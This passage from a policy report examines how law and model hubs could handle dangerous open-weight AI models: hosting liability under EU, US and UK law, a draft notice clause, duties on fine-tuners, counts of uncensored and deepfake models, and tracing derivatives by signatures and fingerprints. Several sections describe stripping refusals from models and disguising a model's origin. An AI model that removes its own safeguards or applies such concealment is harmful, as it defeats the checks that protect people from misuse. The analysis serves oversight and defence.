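| EU Digital Services Act | When it knows a file is illegal, often because of a notice | It can become liable for the file |
| US Section 230 | Never, for most claims under state law | Nothing |
| US copyright law | When it gets a valid notice or otherwise knows of an infringement | It can become liable for damages |
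| British offence on image generators | When it knows a file is a tool for making child sexual abuse images | Criminal prosecution |

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most complete procedure. Every host needs a way for people to report illegal files. A notice counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to see that the file is illegal without detailed legal research, and the host then has to act quickly. If it removes a file, it has to tell the uploader why. Governments can't impose a general duty to monitor, and a host doesn't lose its protection from liability just because it voluntarily searches for illegal files. This last rule would remove hubs' incentive to avoid testing.

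But the Digital Services Act doesn't make any model illegal. Other EU or national laws have to do that, and it is unsettled whether a model counts as illegal content if its maker has ignored the labelling rules in the EU's AI Act. (EU law also puts some duties on people who modify models, which is a separate matter from hosting.)

US copyright law is more exact about notices. A rightsholder has to identify the work and the file, give contact details and state that the complaint is in good faith, so both sides know when the hub's duty to act begins. The procedure doesn't help someone whose face appears in a deepfake unless they own the copyright in the photographs used to make it. A California Legislature analysis lists federal duties to report child abuse material and remove intimate images shared without consent, but these duties concern images, not the models that produce them.

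#### Whether Section 230 overrides the clause

Section 230, a federal law, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. It overrides conflicting state laws, with exceptions for intellectual property and a few other areas. Courts have generally held that a website keeps this protection even after someone tells it about harmful content, so the word "knowingly" may not keep Section 230 from overriding California's clause.

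A recent ruling gives a hub grounds to argue that Section 230 overrides the hosting clause. In August 2025, a federal judge ruled that Section 230 overrode AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. The dispute has since gone to an appeals court. Like AB 2655, the hosting clause requires a website to stop offering something that a user uploaded.

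California has two possible answers. The first is a 2019 ruling in which the federal appeals court that covers the state let Santa Monica forbid rental websites to process bookings for unlicensed homes. But those sites could comply without removing any listings, whereas a hub would have to withdraw or change a file to comply with the hosting clause. The state's better answer is that a model is a working product and not just information. Gorwa and Veale observed that a model is both content and tool, so a court could rule either way. No hub seems to have challenged the clause yet, perhaps because it isn't in force.

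#### The British offence

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, instead makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A host that didn't know it was storing such a tool has a defence if it removes the tool promptly after finding out.

This offence depends on what a model is for. It covers a LoRA trained on abuse images, which California's clause might miss, but not a general image model that a criminal could misuse. Purpose is often easy to prove from the training data or the description, but a careful uploader can hide both. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce abuse images. The change wouldn't affect US law, so hub staff in the United States still couldn't lawfully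 run such tests.

### A clause for dangerous abilities

A legislature could keep California's basic structure and replace the missing label with a dangerous ability. The following draft does this for models in the restricted tier of the hub policy described earlier, and borrows the notice procedure and the protection for voluntary searches from EU law:

> 1. This section applies to a model that exceeds a published capability threshold and has had its safeguards removed.
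> 2. A hosting platform that receives a notice identifying such a model, with reproducible test results, pauses new downloads within one day and decides within five whether this section applies.
> 3. If it does, the platform offers the model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. It gives the uploader its reasons and a way to appeal.
> 4. A platform that finds such a model through its own testing has the same five days and owes no penalty if it meets the deadline.
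> 5. Each model counts as one violation, and each day after the deadline counts as another.

For the abliterated GLM-5.3 models, a researcher could send Hugging Face one set of test results, and the company would have to treat every copy it knew about the same way. Under the fourth clause, a hub that finds a model itself has time to act without paying anything, so testing is safer for the hub than staying ignorant. The fifth clause settles the question of daily penalties.

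The second clause lets anyone with plausible test results interrupt a model's distribution for five days. A competitor could abuse this, so the law should also penalise false notices, as copyright law does. A state that passed the draft would face the same challenge under Section 230 as California, whereas Congress could include an exception to Section 230 in the law.

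## Reaching fine-tuners: thresholds, numbers and anonymity

When a hub disables a dangerous model, the person who made it can upload another the same afternoon. A duty on fine-tuners would apply before anyone else can download the model. How well it could work depends on how many fine-tuners there are, what they make and whether a regulator could find them.

### How many derivatives there are

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the parent models that publishers had recorded. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 146 derivatives and spans five generations. Five of its eighteen direct children are fine-tunes and the rest are compressed versions. Only two of the eighteen have children. Some other lines of descent on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

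On average, a derivative's documentation is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have documentation at least partly generated by software. The licence changes in 15% of parent-child pairs, usually to looser terms. A fine-tuner several steps from the releaser may therefore never see the releaser's warnings. The trees also omit any link that the publisher didn't record, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin won't record it.

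Newer counts vary with the definition. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family in March, or over 200,000 including every model tagged with the Qwen name. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is over 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

In all these counts, a few base models have most of the descendants. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 well-known language models and found that 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026 started from Qwen, and 11% from Meta's Llama. A rule that applied only to derivatives of listed base models could therefore cover many fine-tuners with a short list. The list would have to name individual models, though, since Alibaba has released more than 460 under the Qwen name and many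 are too small to be dangerous.

### What people make with them

Most derivatives seem to be harmless. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose publishers had deliberately removed their refusals. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Together they make up about 0.6% of the site's more than 2 million models. The true share is probably higher, because the search relied largely on names and descriptions. Even so, a duty on every fine-tuner would fall mainly on people who had left the safeguards alone.

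Larger counts in the literature may be too high. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, gathered 17,104 "uncensorship-related" models, but these were search results for terms such as "NSFW" and for the names of popular models. When 10a Labs sorted a similar pool of 17,727 candidates, it discarded 30% as false matches.

Image models are different. *Deepfakes on Demand* examined 15,349 variants of two image-model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and judged from their names and descriptions which ones were designed to imitate a real person. The table gives the share of such variants in each family and hub.

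| Base family | On Hugging Face | On Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.3% | 11% |
| Flux | 14.5% | 35% |

Of the models that imitated real people, 96% targeted women. The figures are from December 2024, before Civitai banned such models, so they are a poor guide to what either site hosts today. But they show that the harmful share can be a hundred times larger in one part of the population than in another, which is a good reason to write separate rules for image and language models.

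It is harder to tell what people do with a language model that no longer refuses. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended one, and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and for writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A language model did the sorting and no human checked its accuracy, so the split is only a rough guide.

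### Who publishes them

There seems to be no count of anonymous publishers. The nearest figure is from Longpre and colleagues, who found that models from users without an organisation received 38.7% of downloads in 2025, up from 16.5% in the years to 2022. But many of these users publish under their real names, and an organisation's page can belong to a group of volunteers who use only pseudonyms.

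How the models are spread among publishers matters more for enforcement, and the data on this are better. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original model without refusals, and 61% of them had published just one. The compressed copies, the versions most people can run at home, come from far fewer accounts, with three making 52% of them. One of the three belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6% of which lacked refusals.

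Deepfake models follow a similar pattern. On Civitai, 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity". Half of them had uploaded one model each, while one had uploaded 975.

### The case against regulating every fine-tuner

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) makes the fullest argument about whether the law should reach fine-tuners. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, and describes two ways a modification can increase risk.

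Fine-tuning can make a model more capable. A biology model fine-tuned on better data may help both a drug company and a terrorist. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Either way, even if a releaser meets every duty the law imposes, a fine-tuner can undo the result.

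They still advise against regulating all fine-tuners directly. The rules would apply to thousands of people and firms, from students to multinationals, and compliance costs would burden the smallest most. Some would stop fine-tuning, and others would ignore the law, expecting not to be caught. The regulator would need many more staff, and there might not be enough experts to write and review good safety assessments for so many models. Fine-tuners may also lack the information to judge risk, since they didn't train the original model.

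According to the report that Constellation Research quotes, people published 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. A regulator that spent one hour on each would need about 47 reviewers for the Qwen family alone, assuming the same working hours as for the hub staff in the earlier estimate.

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for releasers and fine-tuners. If governments regulate releasers, they should require releasers to consider how others might modify a model and to guard against the worst modifications where possible. Governments should meanwhile watch for harm from modified models, and regulate some fine-tuners only if the other measures prove insufficient.

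This order suits closed models much better than open-weight ones, whose releasers can't vet fine-tuners or cut them off. Williams and colleagues concede that many of their proposed duties on releasers would be impractical for open models. A releaser can still test what happens when someone strips the safeguards, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to publish. Once it publishes, only the fine-tuner and the hub can still prevent a dangerous derivative from spreading. The case for some direct duties on fine-tuners is therefore stronger for open-weight models than the paper's general advice suggests.

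The paper would also limit such duties to fine-tuners of already regulated models who significantly altered the safeguards on purpose or knowingly, or who had some other reason to think their change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the releaser. They would have to register with an authority and show either that the change was safe or that new measures contained the risk.

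The paper acknowledges that verified cases of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce" in early 2025, partly because it is hard to prove which model someone used. The deepfake counts came out two months later and partly fill this gap for image models. For hacking and biological weapons, the argument still depends mostly on tests of what the models could do.

### The European Union's compute threshold

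The EU has chosen a much simpler test. Its AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, chiefly to document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

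Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model with 30 billion parameters. The line is a third of that, or 10²⁴. A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

If a fine-tuner updates all 30 billion parameters using 10 million tokens of text, about as much as 75 novels, the equation gives 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than 1/500,000 of the threshold. The fine-tuner would need to train on 5.6 trillion tokens to become a provider.

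Ten million tokens is more than enough to change how a model behaves, and many harmful changes need less. *Deepfakes on Demand* describes tutorials for making a deepfake add-on from about 20 pictures in 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Assuming the card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, this takes 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, a twentieth as many as in the text example. Merging two existing models may involve no training.

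The threshold is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning improves a model's abilities. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically used under 1% of the original training computation. A fine-tuner could therefore make a model far more capable while using only about a thirtieth of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

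Successive fine-tuning creates another gap. If ten people fine-tune a model in turn, each adding a fifth of the compute used to train the original, the last model will have had three times as much training as the original, but none of the ten will have crossed the threshold alone.

The Commission's threshold is meant to determine who must document a new model, not which models are dangerous. A company that spends months retraining an open model for its own product could cross it, and should be able to document what it did. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office expected the threshold to cover very few modifiers. Even a fine-tuner who crossed it in the example would mostly have to do paperwork, because the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" only above 10²⁵ operations. Models with systemic risk carry further duties to test them and reduce their risks. Drafters of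 a safety agreement shouldn't copy the threshold as their only trigger.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

Suppose three fine-tuners start from the same open-weight model, which is above a hacking threshold but refuses most harmful requests.

- A hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the result under a pseudonym, describing it as a model for writing fiction.
- A university laboratory trains the model on virology papers and accidentally pushes it over a biology threshold.
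- A company trains it on customer-service conversations, sells access and also publishes the weights, which 50,000 people download.

A good trigger would catch the hobbyist and the laboratory but not the company.

| Trigger | Hobbyist | Laboratory | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used over a third of the original computing | No | No | No |
| Crosses a capability threshold that its parent didn't | No | Yes | No |
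| Fine-tuner knowingly removed safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Over 10,000 downloads | Not at first | No | Yes |
| Commercial use | No | No | Yes |
| Stated purpose is harmful | No | No | No |

Measured capability is the only trigger that covers the laboratory, but someone has to test the finished model, and a virology group may not know how. A rule could limit the burden by requiring tests only after training on sensitive subjects such as virology or hacking. Williams and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate weapons-related data from general biology. But if the only consequence of a mistake is an unnecessary test, the boundary doesn't have to be exact, particularly if the releaser or a public body supplies the test.

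The capability trigger misses the hobbyist, who added no new ability, so a rule also needs the safeguards trigger. The word "knowingly" protects people who weaken a model by accident, but it requires evidence of what the fine-tuner knew. Such evidence is easy to find if the publisher advertises the change, but hard to find if the publisher describes the model as being for "fiction". A hub could instead send the same harmful requests to the parent and derivative models and compare how often each refuses. The company might also fail this test if its training had weakened the safeguards. It should get a chance to repair the model, while someone who removed the safeguards on purpose should have to meet the full duties.

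Download counts measure how popular a model is, not how dangerous it is, and a duty triggered by them begins too late, because 10,000 people already have the files. Copying also splits the count across accounts. 10a Labs found that other accounts had published about 1,800 compressed copies of one publisher's 192 original models. A hub could still use download counts to decide which models to check first.

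Commercial use is also a poor measure of risk, but it does help identify people a regulator can reach. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refused only 2.2% of requests in a test. Other users then published 73 repackaged versions on Hugging Face. Venice.ai has customers and revenue, so a regulator could require it to test a model before release and fine it for failing to, while a hobbyist could ignore the same order. Commercial use is therefore a better basis for deciding how much a fine-tuner must do than whether the rule applies.

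Fine-tuners can disguise a model's stated purpose as easily here as under a hub's content rules. Of the celebrity models that *Deepfakes on Demand* counted on Civitai, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" but only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Stated purpose is still worth keeping as a criterion for models openly advertised for criminal use, because applying it doesn't require testing the model.

The best rule would cover a derivative if it crosses a capability threshold that its parent didn't, or if its parent was already above a threshold and the derivative's safeguards no longer work. This rule is close to the test Williams and colleagues propose, but it depends more on what the model does and less on what the fine-tuner knew. It would exempt nearly everyone who fine-tunes a small or ordinary model.

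### Reaching publishers who don't give their names

A good trigger doesn't help if nobody knows whom to send the order to. California's procedure for licensees who remove labels has this weakness, since it applies only to an "identifiable" licensee. But a person who wants others to use a model has to host it somewhere, and a hub can set conditions for hosting it without knowing the person's name.

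The first step is to attach the fine-tuner's duties to the upload. Before a hub publishes a derivative of a listed base model, the uploader would name the parent model, say whether the training affected its safeguards and supply the results of a standard test. The hub would rerun a sample of these tests. It would refuse to publish a model if the uploader didn't comply, so it would need no fine or court order. For image models, *Deepfakes on Demand* suggests that hubs should require evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person.

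The same duty should apply to people who compress and repackage models. Three accounts made over half of the copies with refusals removed, so checks on a few busy accounts would cover a large share of the supply. The busiest takes requests from the public and runs a partly automated process, which could include a check on whether a hub had restricted the original model. But these accounts would be easy to replace. Hugging Face no longer hosts the profile or models of one of the three, though 10a Labs says copies of that account's files still circulate.

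Duties at upload would miss anyone who lies about the parent model, unless the hub can match the derivative to its source. They would also miss models shared privately or on sites with no such rule. Ollama runs its own model registry. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation, compared with 14% that mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. An agreement that bound only Hugging Face would leave out a major route to these applications.

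Verified accounts would link the record to a real person. A hub could require identity checks only from people who publish derivatives of high-risk base models, and let them keep a pseudonym in public. An outside company could do the checking and reveal the name only under a court order, which would protect a researcher who has good reason to fear an employer or a government. The workload looks manageable. If a tenth of the 200 or so new Qwen derivatives each day came from high-risk models, there would be about 20 uploads a day to check, many from people already verified. Over 30% of Fortune 500 companies already have verified accounts on Hugging Face, although confirming that an account belongs to a large company is easier than confirming a stranger's identity.

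Some people would pass the check with a borrowed or stolen identity, and others would pass it under their own name and then publish something dangerous, with no earlier record to raise suspicion. Verification limited to high-risk models would also exempt most current publishers, since 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Exempting them is reasonable only while models of that size are weak.

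Shared block lists would stop a banned publisher from moving to another hub. Hubs would exchange fingerprints of banned files and, for verified users, a code that stands for each person without revealing their name. Williams and colleagues point out that refusing people who have broken the rules before would require some kind of central register.

The publisher counts give an upper limit on how much blocking repeat uploaders could achieve. If Civitai had banned every user who uploaded a celebrity model after their first one, and none had returned, the site would have had 2,804 such models instead of 34,439, a fall of 92%. For language models without refusals, the same calculation reduces 3,471 originals to about 1,055, a fall of 70%. The real effect would be much smaller, because hubs take time to notice a model and banned users open new accounts. A block list would work better against deepfakes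 because repeat uploaders make a larger share of them.

A blocklist shared between hubs can't stop anyone's first upload, and exact fingerprints miss altered copies. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because a student banned in error by one hub would lose access to every hub that uses the list. Each entry should therefore state the rule and the evidence, expire after a fixed time unless a hub renews it, and be open to appeal at any of those hubs.

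## Tracing derivative models with signatures and fingerprints

A hub can apply a duty to the derivatives of a dangerous model only if it knows which models those are, and uploaders often don't say. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent model but doesn't require it or check the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models document no parent.

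A signature lets people check that a file is the one its publisher released. A fingerprint, a measurable trait of a model, helps show whether one model was derived from another.

### How signing works

Suppose Moonshot wants hosts to be able to check their copies of K3:

1. Moonshot's software computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one byte.
2. The software lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
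3. Moonshot signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else holds.
4. It publishes the signature alongside the weights.
5. After downloading K3, a host recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with Moonshot's public key. If either check fails, the host shouldn't trust the files.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a free tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the accompanying standard that June. According to OpenSSF, the tool works with models of any format or size, and signers can use a pair of keys, a certificate or the signing service Sigstore.

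It is unclear how many publishers sign their models today. The project's leaders come from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, and Google (2025) said it planned to build the tool into model hubs' upload process. But Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, was still labelled "alpha", which normally means software is at an early stage.

### What a signature can't show

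Signing mainly helps honest publishers and their users. Baseten could confirm that it runs the same K3 that Moonshot tested, and a criminal who added a backdoor couldn't pass the altered model off as Moonshot's. But the signature doesn't show that the model is safe.

A hub can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Fine-tuning or compressing K3 changes the files, so their hashes no longer match and the original signature doesn't connect them to K3. The uploader may be hiding something or may not know about signing. Requiring signatures wouldn't help much, because an anonymous uploader can create a new key in seconds.

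Signatures would be more useful for tracing if fine-tuners also signed a statement that included the parent model's hash. If a model turned out to be compromised, a hub could then find every derivative whose publisher had declared it as the parent. Google hopes to build tamper-proof records on top of signatures, partly to speed up the response in such cases. When publishers lie about the parent or don't declare it, the hub needs evidence from the derivative model itself.

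### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, and the internal units in each layer of a model have no natural order. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 7 in one model to resemble unit 7 in a separately trained model, even if both were trained on the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes each unit a little and leaves it in the same position.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this difference. For each layer, the software pairs the units of one model with the most similar units of the other, using every unit once. It then calculates how well the two orders agree:

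r = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₕ²) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and each d is the difference between a unit's position in the first model and its partner's position in the second. If only the last two units in a five-unit layer have swapped positions, the squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. Real layers have thousands of units, and r is close to 0 for unrelated models. The test converts r into a p-value, the probability that independent models would agree this closely, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

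Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, often with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of its parent's training tokens.

This version assumes that nobody has rearranged the weights to disguise them. A second version works despite some disguises and across different architectures. It detected a derivative even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. Its scores behave like p-values in practice, but this is not mathematically guaranteed.

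Neither version can distinguish a parent model from a sibling, so two separate fine-tunes of Qwen would match both Qwen and each other. Both versions also treat a distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs, as independent of that teacher model because the two share no weights. It can still acquire a dangerous ability from its teacher, so a hub would have to test for that ability directly.

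Hubs also need a test that is quick to run. The tool built by Bin Adil and Aamir reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes or so, and takes about two minutes without a specialised chip. At 4,000 uploads a day, as in the hub staffing estimate, about six computers could check every model. The tool samples the same positions in every model and compares them with samples from 37 base models. In a trial, it ranked the right parent first for all 13 derivatives with documented parents. It also gave no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs.

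The same samples can reveal what is in a merge, a model that someone has made by combining the weights of several others. The merged model's sample is roughly a weighted average of its parents' samples:

merged sample ≈ a₁ × parent₁ + a₂ × parent₂ + …, where the shares a₁, a₂, … add up to 1

The creator of one merge, Monarch-7B, had published the shares of its three parent models as 36%, 34% and 30%. The tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, but still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar. The tool also needs a list of likely parents to start from.

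Another approach is to run the same text through both models and compare their internal activity, which takes more computation. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two weight-based measures clearly fell on some heavily fine-tuned models, while its own activity-based measure stayed close to 1.

### Comparing the outputs

A hub has the weights of every model it stores, but a regulator investigating a commercial app usually sees only the app's outputs. The developer who discovered that Cursor's model was built on Kimi K2.5 had the same limited access.

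Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token:

μ = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

Unrelated models also agree some of the time. The tester therefore measures the suspect's agreement with a set of control models that aren't its parents, and names the candidate as the parent only if its μ is significantly higher than every control's. Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300 (invented figures). The standard test for comparing two proportions gives:

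z = (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.7

A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. If the suspect had agreed with the candidate on only 320 prompts, z would be about 1, and the test would not identify a parent.

On two collections totalling more than 600 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the relationships that existed, and 90–95% of those it reported were real. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because the test began to detect similarities that had other causes. The results also depended on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the relationships reported in the more varied collection were real.

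*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a method that uses even less output. A model is asked repeatedly for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and the method compares how often each answer comes up. Across 165 models on OpenRouter, it identified the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Collecting the data cost about $0.21 per model, so a regulator could use the method to decide which apps to investigate, but it is much too inaccurate to support an accusation.

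### Planting secret responses

A releaser can also fingerprint a model before publishing it by training it to give particular unusual responses to secret prompts called keys. The releaser can later send those keys to a suspect service and check whether it gives the same responses.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 such pairs in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss of quality. When they planted 8,192, more than 60% still worked after fine-tuning. A releaser needs many pairs because testing a key may reveal it, so each key can be safely used only once.

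Using many keys in each test also makes false matches less likely. The method picks each response at random from k plausible but uncommon tokens, so an unrelated model should give the planted response at most one time in k. If a tester sends M keys and requires more than m correct responses, the false-positive rate is at most:

exp(−(2 ÷ M) × (m − M ÷ k)²)

The experiments used k = 3. With 300 keys and a threshold of 150, the limit is exp(−16.7), or about 1 in 17 million. If 60% of the keys survived fine-tuning, a real derivative would give about 180 correct responses and pass easily. 8,192 keys would allow 27 tests of this size.

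Planting keys does not help trace models that are already public, and few releasers seem to do it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked the documentation of sixteen prominent open-weight models for *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and found no mention of any method for tracing them. Some releasers may have planted keys without announcing it, though.

### What fingerprints survive

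| Method | Access needed | Reported accuracy | What it survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching units (Zhu and colleagues) | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs | Long further training; removal of parts of the model | Can't tell parent from sibling |
| Sampling weights (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Part of each model's files | 13 of 13 parents; no false matches in 107 pairs | Fine-tuning; many merges; common forms of compression | Can't match models with added layers |
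| Comparing next tokens (Nikolić and colleagues) | Outputs | 90–95% of reported relationships real; 80–90% found | Most ordinary fine-tuning | Unrelated models can behave alike |
| Planted responses (Nasery and colleagues) | Outputs and secret keys | Depends on the number of keys | Fine-tuning, for over 60% of 8,192 keys | Must be in place before release |

Ordinary fine-tuning does little to hide a model's origin from the best weight-based methods. *Who Built This Model?*, a 2026 paper on patterns in the weights, reports similarity scores above 0.99 between several Qwen models and their fine-tuned versions, even with added noise. Compression also has little effect if the tool can read the file format. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

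Planted fingerprints vary more in how well they survive changes to a model. In tests described in *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning completely erased one earlier scheme and merging quickly erased two, while the paper's own fingerprint still worked nearly every time after merging. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived compression and, in most models, fine-tuning. Developers ran these tests on their own methods, so a hub should want an independent comparison before relying on any of them.

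Deliberate concealment of a model's origin remains an unsolved problem, according to Casper and colleagues. Nikolić and colleagues leave it out of their study, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. Combining several kinds of fingerprint makes concealment harder, but a hub still can't treat the absence of a match as proof that a model is original. Fingerprints should work much better on models from the many uploaders who simply left the parent field blank.

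### Why most matches could be false

Suppose Hugging Face learns that a model is dangerous and compares it with two million others, using a test that wrongly matches 1 unrelated model in 1,000:

2,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 2,000 false matches

If 200 models descend from the dangerous one and the test finds 180 of them, only 180 of about 2,180 matches, or 8%, are real. A hub that automatically removed every match would take down about 2,000 unrelated models.

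To expect no more than one false match per search, the hub would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 2 million. Output tests are far less accurate. Bruckner's method, which checks whether a service runs the model it names, has an error rate of 7.3%. At that rate, two million comparisons would produce 146,000 false matches.

Screening new uploads is easier because the hub can compare them with a short list of dangerous base models. With 4,000 uploads a day and 100 models on the list, it would make 400,000 comparisons a day. A false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 400 false matches a day. A rate of 1 in a million would produce about one every two or three days, which a single reviewer could handle.

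Small trials can't show that a test is this accurate. Finding no false matches in 107 pairs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.8%, or 56,000 false matches in 2 million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2 million, researchers would need about 6 million independent comparisons with no false matches.

The first version of the test by Zhu and colleagues has an advantage here because its p-values limit false matches by design. A hub could require a p-value below 1 in 2 million for a match and still recognise related models with p-values near 10⁻³⁰⁰. It could screen models with the faster sampling tool and run this test only on the matches. The p-value accounts for chance matches, but not for errors caused by a mislabelled file or a bug in the hub's software.

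A correct match isn't enough reason to remove a model either. The two models may be siblings, the fine-tuner may have had permission, or the derivative may have lost the dangerous ability. A match should therefore start a review, in which staff apply a second kind of test, ask the uploader for an explanation and check the model's abilities and safeguards. If the dangerous model is in the restricted tier of the hub policy described earlier, the hub could pause new downloads of a strong match during the review.

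Reviewers would also benefit from results that show uncertainty. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, also from 2026, proposes a method that returns a set of possible relatives at a chosen confidence level instead of a single verdict. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation a tracing tool's worst mistake, so their tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from a particular model.

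### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community claimed on GitHub that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in four parts of each layer's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another. This gave four curves per model, with one point per layer. Pangu's curves correlated with Qwen's at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also found close matches between models known to be related, including one that Alibaba had expanded from a smaller model in roughly the way they accused Huawei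 of doing.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, TMTPost reports. Huawei acknowledged drawing on other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but Huawei could have done so and still trained its own weights.

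The correlation was unusual enough to justify an investigation, but it couldn't establish where Pangu's weights came from. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below 0.927. The main comparison covered only twelve models, or 66 pairs, far too few to estimate how often unrelated models score this high. Each curve also has only a few dozen points, and two curves that rise steadily through the layers will correlate strongly even if the models have nothing else in common.

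Bin Adil and Aamir report that the accusers' GitHub repository later disappeared, without saying why, and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. Because both companies had published their weights, an independent laboratory could have run the second test by Zhu and colleagues, which works across architectures and looks for shared parts. Huawei could also have let outside experts examine its training records and early saved versions of Pangu, which would show whether training had started from random numbers or from Qwen.

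## Learning from app stores, payment networks and domain registrars

Tracing can show a hub which models descend from a dangerous one, but the hub may still refuse to act. A company that the hub depends on can sometimes force it to act by threatening to withdraw its service. Card networks, phone app stores and the organisation that accredits domain registrars have all enforced rules this way, mostly through contracts. The table compares them on five points that matter for copying the approach.

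| | Card payments | App stores | Domain names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the position | Visa and Mastercard in most countries, with many processors under them | Apple and Google, for most phones outside China | ICANN, for endings such as .com |
| Which contract carries the rule | Network rules that banks and processors pass on to each website | The store's agreement with the developer | An accreditation agreement with each registrar |
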